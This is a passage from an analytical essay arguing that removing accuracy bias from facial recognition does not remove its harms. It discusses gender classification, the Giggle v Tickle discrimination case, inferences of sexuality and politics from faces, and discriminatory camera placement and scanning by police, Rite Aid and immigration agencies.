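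Keyes (2019) argues in *The Body Instrumental* that gender recognition spreads essentialism, the belief that a social category reflects a fixed inner or bodily nature that all its members share. The essay opens with ticket machines in Berlin that scanned buyers' faces on Equal Pay Day in 2019 and gave women a discount. The purpose was friendly, but Keyes thinks that once such a tool is part of everyday life, "we begin to treat how the tool sees reality as reality itself". If software mistakes long-haired men for women, people at first call it a bug. Once the software is everywhere, Keyes argues, they start to think something is wrong with long-haired men, and some of those men come to agree.

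This happens only if people notice the labels, take them as evidence about bodies and then treat somebody worse. A ticket machine that charges men more makes its labels obvious, but an advertising screen may store a label that no passer-by sees. People also believed that gender depended on the body long before anyone built a classifier, so the software may add little to that belief.

Errors could even weaken the effect. One of the trans people whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed said she would think a machine that misgendered her was stupid. A classifier that made ridiculous mistakes daily might persuade people that gender can't be read from a face, whereas one that was right 98 times in 100 would look like proof that it can. Removing bias could therefore spare individuals a wrong label while making the software more convincing to everyone else.

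### Making people fit the category

The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how classifying people changes them. His London Review of Books article *Making Up People* describes what happened after a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the new behaviour to the standard symptoms, and therapists began to draw out more personalities. In what Hacking calls a looping effect, a classification changes the people it covers and the classifiers then have to revise it, which makes those people "moving targets".

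Hacking claims that people could live as a "multiple" in 1985, with the expectations, friends and self-understanding that went with it, but that nobody could in 1955. He doesn't mean that doctors invented the patients' unhappiness. He says the same of high-functioning autism, although he thinks it absurd to suggest that no autistic people existed before the diagnosis. A gender classifier could have a looping effect in this sense even if gender had a biological basis.

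In Hacking's account, a classification works together with institutions, experts and a body of accepted knowledge. Multiple personality, for example, had clinics, conferences and television talk shows. An advertising camera has no such support, so Keyes turns to an older instrument that had it. In 1966, the endocrinologist Harry Benjamin published a scale that sorted trans patients into six types, and doctors used it to decide who should get hormones and surgery. His idea of a normal life was heterosexual and conventionally masculine or feminine. Keyes writes that some trans people lied to doctors to get treatment, and that others decided they weren't really trans because they didn't fit the expected story.

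The scale is good evidence that a classification can change what people say and believe about themselves. But doctors who used it could refuse treatment, which gave patients a strong reason to adapt. Hacking mentions a rival view that treatments change people and ideas do not. If that is even partly right, a gender label will change very little on an advertising screen but could change a lot at the door of a changing room.

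People can also adapt by resisting. Doctors treated homosexuality as an illness from the late nineteenth century, but gay people eventually took back control of how others classified them. A looping effect is therefore not oppressive in itself, but it becomes oppressive when people suffer severely for not fitting an unjust category.

A system can look better than it is when people adapt to it. Suppose the camera at a women's gym rejects five of every 100 women because they have short hair, and three of the five grow their hair to get in. The camera's accuracy for women rises from 95 to 98 per cent, though the software has not changed. A tester who measured only errors would record an improvement and miss that it came from women changing their appearance.

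### Enforcing a boundary

In 2016, North Carolina passed a law that restricted the use of public toilets by the sex recorded at birth. Enforcing such a rule consistently requires checking everyone who enters, which a camera could do cheaply. Keyes calls gender recognition in toilets and changing rooms an "algorithmic bathroom bill". An inaccurate camera would turn away some masculine-looking women who are not trans, as well as trans women. Correcting its errors would let in the women who are not trans, but it would also exclude every trans woman.

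In an Australian case, software and people divided this work. Sall Grover founded Giggle for Girls, a phone app she marketed as a safe space for women. New users uploaded a selfie, and another company's software assessed whether the face looked like a man's or a woman's. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), Giggle had set the software below its maximum reliability so that it would err towards letting people in.

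In February 2021, the software accepted a selfie from Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman whose reissued birth certificate records her as female. She read other users' posts for several months. But Giggle's staff could review photographs the software had accepted, and they removed a substantial number of users this way. By early October somebody, probably Grover, had removed Tickle. Grover did not remember doing it, but told the court, "I would have seen the photo and just gone, Male, and blocked". When Tickle emailed to ask what had gone wrong, Grover apologised and offered to look into it personally. Grover then looked at the selfie, judged that it showed a man and blocked Tickle's phone number.

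The software therefore let Tickle in, and a person excluded her. Which of them made a mistake depends on what the label was meant to classify. The software's result matched Tickle's gender identity and her current birth certificate. But Giggle's rule was about sex at birth, and by that standard the software made an error and Grover corrected it. A classifier that applied Giggle's rule perfectly would have rejected Tickle from the start.

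Tickle sued for discrimination, which can be direct or indirect. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. In 2024, the trial judge found only indirect discrimination, because Tickle had not proved that Grover knew Tickle was trans. The judge awarded her 10,000 Australian dollars. On 15 May 2026, three appeal judges doubled the award after finding that Giggle and Grover had directly discriminated against Tickle, both by removing her and by refusing to let her back.

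Two points decided the appeal, and both would matter for any system that automatically decides whom to admit. Australian law defines gender identity to include gender-related appearance, so the judges held that excluding Tickle could be discrimination even if Grover did not know she was trans. Otherwise, they reasoned, someone who refused to accept that trans women are women could escape the law by denying that the protected trait exists. Giggle argued that it would have excluded any man who looked like Tickle, and so had not treated her worse than anyone else. The court instead compared her with a cisgender woman who wanted to join, because comparing her with a man would have repeated the discrimination she complained of.

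The judges did not have to decide whether a rejection by software would be unlawful, because the software had accepted her, but their reasoning seems to cover that case too. A company that set a classifier to reject masculine faces could hardly defend itself by saying that the classifier did not identify who was trans.

Giggle's remaining defence was that the app promoted equality between men and women, which the law allows as a "special measure". The appeal court held that such a measure is not a defence to a claim about gender identity, and in September 2026 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) disagrees with both courts. It argues that Parliament meant special measures to be a defence against every kind of discrimination claim, and that the appeal judges admitted theirs was not the most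 natural reading. It adds that the High Court's refusal sets no binding precedent.

The case also did not outlaw every women-only space. The Federal Court of Australia stressed that Giggle had not argued that any of the law's general exemptions applied, which include services that only one sex can use and some competitive sports. Many people think women have good reason to want a space without anyone born male and would call Giggle's rule fair, while others consider it oppressive. Neither side's argument depends on how accurately a camera can apply the rule.

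True information can do similar harm without any gate. The same blog describes a September 2026 ruling in which a New South Wales tribunal awarded 35,000 Australian dollars to a trans health worker. The employer had asked for the worker's previous names in a standard check before an internal transfer. The person asking knew the worker and was due to sit on the interview panel, and the worker feared being revealed as trans by the names. The tribunal called this indirect discrimination, though the blog calls that ruling wrong too. A classifier that correctly reported sex at birth could reveal that someone is trans without anyone asking for their previous names.

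### Failing to recognise someone

Philosophers also use "recognition" to mean being regarded by other people both as an equal and as the particular person one is. Charles Taylor and Axel Honneth argue that people need such regard to develop a healthy sense of themselves. In Honneth's version, love supports self-confidence, equal rights support self-respect, and esteem for what is distinctive about a person supports self-esteem.

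Rosalie Waelen (2022), in *The struggle for recognition in the age of facial recognition technology*, applies this to the software and finds three ways in which it can fail people:

- **Misidentification.** If a company sells phones that often fail to unlock for Black owners, the owners may conclude that they matter less than other customers. This harms self-respect, and it needs an error.
- **Miscategorisation.** Some systems kept reporting that Asian people were blinking. Waelen thinks this kind of mistake harms self-esteem, and a single one can be enough if it is demeaning.
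- **Missing a person's own sense of identity.** A non-binary customer walks into a clothes shop, where a camera labels them female and a screen tells them that dresses are on sale. The system has worked exactly as its developer intended.

Debiasing would fix the problem with the phones and probably the one with the blinking. It could help the non-binary customer only if the developer also changed the list of labels, and even then the system's label would be a guess.

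The shop's label is wrong if it is supposed to report gender identity, since the customer is not a woman, but not if it is supposed to report the gender strangers perceive. Waelen's further complaint, that the camera deprives customers of the chance to tell the shop who they are, applies in both cases. On its own this seems a slight wrong. A woman whom the camera labels correctly has had no say either, and most women in that position would probably not feel they had lost anything important. The harm becomes serious when the label also conflicts with the person's identity.

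Waelen notes that not every misdescription is misrecognition, since a misspelled name in a passport takes away nobody's rights or esteem. She accepts that researchers would still have to find out whether a label from a machine harms a person's sense of worth the way a label from another person would. She also says that misrecognition may not be severe enough to justify limiting facial recognition, although she wants developers and lawmakers to take it seriously.

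### Whether the facts settle how to classify someone

Two philosophers explain why these objections to classification can't be dismissed as objections to the truth, even when a category is real and the system puts people in it correctly.

In *Ontic Injustice* (2020), Katharine Jenkins argues that a society can wrong someone simply by making them a member of a social kind, a category that exists because people give its members certain powers and restrictions. Judges, for example, can pass sentences but may not have certain business interests. In Cardiff University's *On “Choosing Reality”* (2022), Jenkins gives the example of a slave in Jamaica in the 1820s. Members of that kind had no protection against exploitation, violence or murder, so they had been wronged before any particular owner did anything. Even a fully accurate register of the slaves in Jamaica would not have justified slavery.

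This argument applies to a gender classifier only if the label comes with restrictions. A label in a file that nobody opens doesn't make anyone a member of a group. The Berlin ticket machines attached a small consequence to their labels, and Giggle attached a larger one.

Some people hold that gender is a biological kind, which would exist whatever society did. Jenkins replies that practices often depart from natural kinds for good reasons. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but jewellers and buyers call both jade, and whether they should stop depends on what they want jade for. The comparison shows that a biological difference does not by itself determine what a social practice should be. Someone, such as a doctor, may still have a good reason to follow the difference in a particular case.

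Robin Dembroff, in *Real Talk on the Metaphysics of Gender*, aims at a similar target, the assumption that people should be classified as men only if they really are men, and likewise for every other gender. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The categories in use in a society can be unjust, either because they shut out people who ought to belong or because a category that ought to exist does not.
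2. Classifying people by the existing categories helps to keep those categories in place, through looping effects like the ones Hacking describes.
3. The dominant gender categories are unjust in both ways. They treat trans men and women as marginal members at best, and they have no place for non-binary people.
4. So the facts about who belongs to the dominant categories should not decide how people are classified.

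Voting illustrates the second step. When the law excluded women, an official who turned every woman away from the polls classified eligible voters correctly and also helped maintain the exclusion. For the third step, Dembroff cites official records, among other evidence. As of 2018, every American state registered babies as male or female, and only four states and Washington, D.C. let people choose a non-binary marker later.

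Dembroff thinks there are many gender categories, which vary between communities, and that the dominant ones may well exclude some trans people, which Dembroff sees as a reason to change them. The more common reply is that trans men really are men and that their opponents have the facts wrong. It follows from Dembroff's view that even a machine that tracked the dominant categories perfectly would not show how people should be treated.

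Deciding what should replace the facts is harder. Dembroff suggests that those who want mainstream society to include trans people should work to bring in the gender categories that trans and queer communities already use. Dembroff also describes an approach that would base classification on a theory of gender justice. It would have to begin with difficult questions, such as how to balance people's control over their own gender against a society's need to coordinate. Jenkins adds the qualification that people may sometimes need to follow an unjust category to reduce its effects. An audit of whether recruiters favour people they perceive as men is one example. The two arguments show that a label isn't acceptable just because it is accurate, though the purpose of using it may still justify its use.

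### Sexuality, politics and character

The claim that removing bias is enough is harder to defend when software infers hidden traits from faces, because many people have a strong interest in the software being wrong about them. For *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans*, a paper on detecting sexual orientation, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018) ran photographs of white Americans from a dating website through an existing face matching network. They then trained a simple classifier on the resulting templates to predict whether each person was looking for men or women. When given one photograph each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, the classifier picked the gay man 81 per cent of the time. It scored 71 per cent on the same task for women, and guessing would score 50 per cent. People who looked at the same photographs scored 61 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women.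 With five photographs of each person, the classifier's scores rose to 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women.

Wang and Kosinski thought that hormones before birth might affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov proposed a simpler explanation in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* (2018). They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and found that make-up, glasses and facial hair varied with sexual orientation. Given one lesbian and one heterosexual woman, guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was heterosexual, and tossing a coin if both or neither did, was right 63 per cent of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions raised the figure to 70 per cent, almost the same as the score of Wang and Kosinski's software. They also noted that heterosexual men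 more often photograph themselves from below, which makes the jaw look larger.

The survey showed that the dating photographs could not establish a difference in the faces themselves, though it did not rule one out. A 2019 replication by John Leuner supported this conclusion. He could still predict orientation better than chance after heavily blurring the pictures, so at least some of the information came from something other than fine facial details.

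Later work on politics separated face from style more carefully. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial Recognition Technology Can Expose Political Orientation From Naturalistic Facial Images*, analysed pictures of more than a million people from Facebook and dating websites. The software told a liberal from a conservative in 72 per cent of pairs, or 69 per cent when both people had the same age, gender and ethnicity. Hair, glasses and expression could again explain much of this. In 2024, Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang therefore photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions, no jewellery or make-up, and their hair pulled back. After removing the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, they still found a correlation of 0.22 between the software's predictions and people's political views. The predictions therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in those views (0.22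 squared), which is much too little to reveal what any one person thinks.

The cause of the pattern hardly matters to somebody in danger, because police in a country that punishes homosexuality could use a prediction based on eyeshadow as readily as one based on jaw shape. If grooming is the cause, people can protect themselves by changing how they look, but then they are under the pressure to adapt that Hacking's account would predict.

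Suppose such a police force scans 10,000 men, of whom 700 are gay, with a system that is equally accurate for gay and heterosexual men. If *a* is the accuracy, then

share of flagged men who are gay = 700*a* / (700*a* + 9,300(1 − *a*))

| Accuracy for both groups | Gay men flagged | Heterosexual men flagged | Share of flagged men who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 560 | 1,860 | 23% |
| 95% | 665 | 465 | 59% |
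| 99% | 693 | 93 | 88% |

The system is unbiased in every row. Improving its accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent protects 1,767 heterosexual men from a false label and exposes another 133 gay men. If the police would persecute everyone on the list regardless of its accuracy, the more accurate system would harm fewer people overall. But higher accuracy is dangerous here mainly because it makes the system worth using. A government has little reason to act on a list on which three names in four are wrong, while a list on which nearly nine in ten are right might lead it to scan the whole country.

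Inferences about character, such as whether someone is trustworthy or likely to commit a crime, have a different defect. Nothing could confirm them the way a person can confirm whether they are gay or how they vote, so developers have to use substitutes such as strangers' opinions or arrest records. Even a system that predicted arrests without error would not detect a criminal nature, because arrests also depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. A more accurate system would only reflect those police decisions more closely.

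Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, place all these systems in the tradition of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. They use the title's term for software that infers or ranks people's protected traits, character, abilities or future prospects from how they look or behave. They call this software oppressive and unjust, and propose abolishing it. The connection to physiognomy is sometimes explicit. Keyes quotes an early paper on gender recognition in which the researchers hoped the same approach could "scientifically test" physiognomy.

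This objection has two parts. The first is that such software is pseudoscience because it makes errors. This is convincing for judgments of character and for strong claims about individuals, but it would be weaker if the predictions improved. The second is that the software is oppressive because it ranks people or exposes what they have chosen to keep private, which would apply more strongly to a system that worked. Stark and Hutson go further and hold that physiognomy is intrinsic to computer vision when developers apply it to people. That seems too broad, for much the same reason as Stark's claim about matching, since a system that finds a face in order to focus a camera does not rank people or infer anything about their character.

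### Age as a contrast

Estimating age is a less troubled kind of classification because a person's date of birth does not depend on how they look, who is judging or which categories a society prefers. A tester can subtract the true age from the estimate and report the average error in years for each group, so a developer trying to remove bias knows what success would be. A person with no birth record still has a true age, even if nobody knows it.

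People can also get a wrong label corrected when both sides agree on what would disprove it. If a camera at a supermarket till judges a 20-year-old to be 17, she can show her identity card and buy the wine. Tickle's birth certificate recorded her as female, but it would not have helped her, because Grover did not accept that a legal change of sex made anyone a woman.

A correct age label can still do harm. An employer could use it to hide job advertisements from people over 50, and a customer may dislike a screen that offers her products for the elderly. But few people regard their age as different from the one on their birth certificate, so a correct estimate seldom conflicts with how they see themselves. People who object to an age label therefore usually object to how someone uses it.

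### Whether machine labels change people

Boundary enforcement does harm whatever its psychological effects, because a person who cannot get in has lost something. The other mechanisms depend on machine labels changing what people believe, how they behave or how they value themselves, and there is little direct evidence of that. Keyes argues from the history of medicine, Hacking from psychiatry, and Waelen from a theory about relations between human beings. The trans people in Hamidi's interviews were reacting to hypothetical situations.

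Experiments on related questions suggest that such effects are possible. Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek (2012), in *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism*, showed children and adults a picture book about "Zarpies", an invented group of people. Some heard general statements about what Zarpies do, and others heard the same facts about one Zarpie at a time. Those who heard the general statements were more likely to conclude that Zarpies shared a deep, inborn nature. General statements about a group can therefore produce this belief, known as essentialism, but a camera that labels one face at a time makes no general statement.

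In *An Audience of One* (2016), Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek studied labels closer to those a machine assigns. They found that people who thought an advertisement had been targeted at them because of their online behaviour came to see themselves more as the kind of person it implied, such as someone who cared about the environment. This happened only when the implied label was plausible given what they had done. If gender labels work the same way, a correct or nearly correct label would influence people more than an absurd one, which would weaken the argument that removing bias is enough. But gender is a much more settled part of most people's identity than concern for the environment, so the effect might be far smaller.

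A better test would randomly assign volunteers to use one of four versions of a phone app every day for several months. The first version would use software to label the user's gender from a selfie and would display the label. The second would display the same kind of label, but a human reviewer would choose it and the app would tell the user so. The third would ask users to state their gender, and the fourth would not mention gender. Before and after, researchers would measure how far the volunteers thought of gender as fixed in the body, how they treated unconventional-looking applicants in a mock hiring task, and how they dressed in their own photographs.

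The key comparison is between people who received only correct labels from the software and similar people in the other groups. If the software's users became more essentialist than those who stated their own gender, that would support Keyes. If users labelled by a human reviewer changed just as much, the cause would be being labelled by someone else, whether a person or software, and replacing the software with a human reviewer would not help.

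Such effects would probably be small, so the experiment would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. To detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, each group would need about 1,600 people, or 6,400 in all. Researchers would need to recruit trans and non-binary volunteers separately, tell them beforehand that the software might misgender them, and let them stop at any time. Even a clear negative result would cover only a few months of one app, while Keyes's prediction concerns people who meet such labels everywhere for years.

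## Discrimination when the system identifies people correctly

The operators of a face matching system decide whose photographs to store, where to put the cameras, whom to scan and what to do after a match. If those decisions treat racial groups unequally, some people will face more suspicion than others even if the system never makes a mistake. The first premise of the sufficiency argument, that unequal errors cause the discriminatory effects, would then be false for face matching.

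### Whose photographs the police hold

Even a perfect search can identify a culprit only if the culprit's photograph is in the database. Suppose cameras record 100 burglars from each of two groups, and police already hold photographs of 40 burglars from the first group and 10 from the second. The search will identify only those 50 people. No innocent person comes under suspicion, but a burglar from the first group is four times as likely to be arrested. This might be fair if the first group's burglars had longer criminal records, but it is harder to defend if police had simply arrested people from that group more readily.

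Black people are overrepresented in American mugshot databases, according to *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can’t Tell Black People Apart*, a Scientific American opinion article by researchers who study police use of the software. One reason may be that officers spend more time in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used anonymous smartphone data to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 of the largest American cities. Officers spent 0.36 per cent more time in a neighbourhood for each extra percentage point of Black residents. At that rate, a neighbourhood that is 60 per cent Black gets about 18 per cent more police time than one that is 10 per cent Black. A disparity remained after the researchers controlled for population density, residents' socioeconomic status and crime-driven demand for policing.

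Differences in police presence statistically explained 57 per cent of the higher arrest rate in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. This does not prove that patrols caused the extra arrests, because making arrests also adds to the time officers spend in a neighbourhood.

How well arrests reflect offending depends on the crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but that police arrest Black people for possession at about twice the rate. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found a different pattern for violent crime. Within the same state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and forcible rape. They generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery, largely because arrest rates were lower in places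 with more Black offenders. One explanation the study offers is that police put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. A mugshot database could therefore contain too many Black drug users and too few Black robbers, compared with white people who commit the same crimes, and unfair policing could cause both.

A facial search of custody photographs finds only people who are already in the database, so the arrests that follow add more photographs but do not widen the imbalance by adding new people. Those arrests could keep people in the database for longer if they delay the deletion of old records. Most new people enter the database through ordinary police work, which debiasing the software does not change.

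British police also keep photographs they should have deleted. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors who examined the national database searches in 2026 found such images. When Welsh forces launched a face-scanning app for officers' phones, the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained that South Wales Police would search "thousands of unlawfully held photos" with every scan. If police arrest people from some group more often on weak grounds, the files will contain more innocent people from that group. A better algorithm would not help people whose photographs should have been deleted, and would recognise them more reliably in a crowd.

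### Where the cameras stand

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used cameras to look for suspected shoplifters as they entered its stores. In a complaint against the company, the FTC (2023), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that about 80 per cent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group. About 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. If s is the share of all Rite Aid stores that had the software, then

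share of stores with the software, non-white areas = 0.60s / 0.20 = 3s

share of stores with the software, white areas = 0.40s / 0.80 = 0.5s

A store in a non-white area was therefore about six times as likely to have facial recognition. The percentages are rounded and describe neighbourhoods rather than customers, so the difference in how often customers of each race passed a camera may have been smaller or larger. Rite Aid had prioritised what it called "urban" areas and stores on public transport routes. The FTC alleged that the company never considered whether this would affect minorities more.

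Rite Aid's software produced thousands of false positives, and alerts in Black and Asian areas were more likely to have low confidence scores. Better software would have prevented many of the confrontations, but it would not have changed the watchlist. The company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they added at least tens of thousands of people, whose pictures Rite Aid generally kept indefinitely. Staff could add someone without a conviction if the company believed the person had committed or attempted a crime in a store, or if the police had sent a notice. For most entries, Rite Aid instructed employees to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

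Even if the software had identified everyone correctly, every store with the cameras could have turned away a teenager whom a guard had wrongly accused. A shoplifter who went only to suburban stores without cameras would not have been turned away.

Rite Aid settled the case under terms that barred it from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. The company said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*.

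The same dispute has arisen over police cameras. After Amnesty International reported more facial recognition in the non-white areas of New York, its researcher Matt Mahmoudi called the prevalence of cameras "a digital stop and frisk", after the city police's practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. Good Morning America reported that a police spokesman told ABC News such stops had fallen by more than 90 per cent and that officers based the remaining ones on descriptions from victims, most often members of the same community. This is a reasonable defence of the stops, but it does not explain why non-white areas would have more cameras.

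Facial recognition can also disadvantage a group by correctly identifying its members more often than other people. In a Cambridge test of the live system used by Essex Police, the software correctly identified about half of the people on a watchlist, and false positives were extremely rare. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, said that an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

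This is still a bias that a developer could try to remove, because the system missed more people from the other groups. But the disadvantage fell on Black people, the group with the fewest missed matches, so someone who checked only whether the software worked well enough for them would have found no problem.

People who are not on a watchlist may also change their behaviour. Home Office surveys found that members of minority groups were more likely to avoid places with live facial recognition, including town centres, according to Big Brother Watch's *Mass expansion of facial recognition will “perpetuate existing biases”* (2025). If the software improved, people who stay away for fear of a false match might return, but those who distrust what the police will do with a correct match probably would not.

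### Whom officers choose to scan

South Wales Police give officers an app that photographs a person's face and compares it with custody photographs and other databases. The officer chooses whom to scan, whereas a fixed camera scans everyone who passes. London's Metropolitan Police began a similar trial with 100 officers in November 2026, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

That month the Guardian published figures on the South Wales scans, which Big Brother Watch had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises them. In 2025, 24 per cent of the people officers chose to scan were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7 per cent of residents and 11 per cent of people arrested in the area.

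To compare the scanning rates, divide each group's share of the scans by its share of the population. The other 76 per cent of scans fell on the other 93 per cent of residents, so

(24 / 7) ÷ (76 / 93) ≈ 4.2

A resident from an ethnic minority was about 4.2 times as likely to be scanned as a white resident. If every scan had the same chance of a false match, whatever the person's race, false matches would be proportional to scans. Minority residents would therefore still experience about 4.2 times as many false matches per person as white residents.

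Residents may be the wrong base, since police are supposed to scan people for a reason. Using arrests instead gives

(24 / 11) ÷ (76 / 89) ≈ 2.6

Officers scanned only 271 people in the year, 257 adults and 14 children, and about 65 of them were from ethnic minorities. If we treat those scans as a sample of how the force usually behaves, the true minority share could plausibly be from 19 to 29 per cent. The first ratio would then be between about 3.1 and 5.5, and the second between about 1.9 and 3.3. The disparity is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, although its size is uncertain.

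False matches are probably the smaller part of the harm. Even if one scan in 1,000 produced a false match, 271 scans a year would produce only about one every four years. But people are stopped and scanned every time, including those for whom the software correctly finds no match in any database.

The reasons for the scans complicate the comparison with arrests. More than half concerned people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. Officers also scanned people they thought might harm themselves or others, and about one scan in ten was for a suspected missing person. Suppose 140 of the 271 scans concerned crime and minorities made up 11 per cent of those, the same as their share of arrests. That would be about 15 people, so the other 50 people from minorities would have to be among the remaining 131 scans, making up 38 per cent of them. The disparity in those scans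 would be even larger, although scans meant to help someone in danger may be less objectionable than scans of suspects.

The force acknowledged that the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality". It said that its use of the app was limited and at an early stage, that each scan depended on the circumstances, and that supervisors scrutinised the scans. It is reviewing its approach.

British police have shown a similar pattern with mobile fingerprint checks. The Justice Gap describes a report in which Black people were four times as likely as white people to be stopped and scanned, and Asian people twice as likely. The comparison rests on only eight forces, because the others that replied either did not collect ethnicity data or refused to provide it. It still suggests that replacing facial recognition with another way of identifying people would not make officers more even-handed in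 choosing whom to check.

### Face scans by immigration agents

American immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which captures a face or fingerprints and searches several federal databases. In January 2026 the State of Illinois and the City of Chicago sued the federal government over the app. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that they alleged agents had used it more than 100,000 times since about June 2025. According to the lawsuit, people cannot decline a scan, and the government keeps the images for 15 years, even those of citizens who are never arrested.

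One incident in the lawsuit involves Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago resident who told agents that he was an American citizen but had no identification with him. The agents allegedly handcuffed him, put him in an unmarked car and scanned his face, then confirmed his citizenship and let him go. Accurate software may have shortened the detention, but if the agents had no good reason to stop him, the main wrong happened before they scanned his face.

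According to Vanderbilt Law School, the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the immigration agencies, told the Washington Post that Mobile Fortify was subject to "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data access, use and retention. Such limits might protect Gutierrez's photograph from misuse, but they do not determine whom an agent decides to scan.

There is strong evidence that immigration agents have chosen people by race in at least one region. A federal judge in California ruled in October 2026 that agents could not detain people solely because they looked Latino or seemed to be working-class Latinos. She cited a "mountain of evidence", including body-camera footage and text messages with racial slurs, according to *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* (Matthews, 2026). Latino citizens also told the court that agents had disregarded their attempts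 to prove their citizenship. The order is preliminary, and the government has appealed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court had sided with the immigration agency in a dispute over such stops. Techdirt's *SCOTUS Says ICE Can Use The Family Guy Skin Color Chart* (2025) criticised the Supreme Court's order for giving no real explanation.

The California ruling concerns stops, not the app, but an agent could also discriminate in choosing whom to scan. Suppose an agent passes two people who have overstayed their visas, one Irish and one Mexican, and scans only the Mexican because of how he looks. If the app matches his face correctly, the result will show his correct immigration status but not that the agent ignored the Irishman, and no test of the software would detect that choice.

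*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that Black migrants face both more surveillance and less accurate software. Equal error rates would remove only the difference in accuracy. The paper describes how agents in Minnesota collected people's details before knowing their immigration status, so relatives and neighbours of the people the agents were looking for could also end up in the system. A count of scans by race, like the one from South Wales, would help show how much more often Black migrants are scanned.

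More people may soon make these choices. The immigration agency ICE planned to offer a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies, according to *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). Some local police already had access by June 2026, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

### When an ethnic group is the target

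Chinese police have used facial recognition to look for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the north-western region of Xinjiang, whereas the stated purpose of the scans in South Wales and the United States does not mention race. In 2019 the New York Times reported that police in other parts of China were using cameras to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance, and that the system in one city, Sanmenxia, had checked whether people were Uyghurs about 500,000 times in a month. In 2020 the surveillance research group IPVM published a document in which Huawei recorded a successful test of a "Uyghur alarm" in another company's software. Huawei said this was only a test.

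When police use facial recognition to look for Uyghurs, a mistake can protect someone, as it can with software that infers sexual orientation. If a developer added thousands of Uyghur faces to the training data until the system was as accurate for Uyghurs as for the Han majority, the police would find more of the people they were looking for.

These systems classify faces by ethnicity, but face matching can be used for the same purpose. Chinese identity cards record the holder's ethnicity, so officials could fill a watchlist with photographs of Uyghurs and search for each person individually. The matching software would not need ethnic labels, and its error rates could be the same for every group. The Chinese government has defended its measures in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism. That might justify looking for particular suspects, but a person's ethnicity is not evidence against them.

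### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination does not require misidentifying anyone. An agent who scans a man because he looks Latino discriminates directly, even if the app identifies him correctly and he is in the country illegally. A Uyghur alarm builds the same kind of discrimination into the software.

Rite Aid's choice of stores looks more like indirect discrimination, because a preference for urban stores is not explicitly based on race. The company might have tried to justify it by showing that theft was worse in those stores and that guards or locked cabinets would not have been enough. If managers had used "urban" as a polite word for "Black", the discrimination would have been direct. The FTC did not have to settle this, because it sued under a law against unfair business practices.

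The South Wales figures are consistent with either direct or indirect discrimination. Officers may have scanned people partly because of their ethnicity, or they may have followed a neutral rule, such as scanning anyone in a particular district who could not prove their identity. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a police force can defend a neutral rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but it generally has no such defence for treating someone worse because of their race.

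Keeping everybody's custody photograph is also a neutral practice, but it disadvantages groups that police arrest more often. It is easier to justify for convicted burglars than for people whom police released without charge. A force could hardly justify keeping a photograph that the law already required it to delete.

American constitutional law offers less protection against indirect discrimination. In Washington v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court held that unequal effects breach the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection only if there is also a discriminatory purpose. Gurmu and colleagues appeal instead to the international convention on racial discrimination, which they say obliges the United States to prevent both direct and indirect discrimination.

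Equal error rates matter in some of these cases. A police force would find it easier to justify a neutral practice if the software seldom implicated innocent people. But accuracy does not rebut a claim that officers chose someone because of race.

### Arrests across American cities

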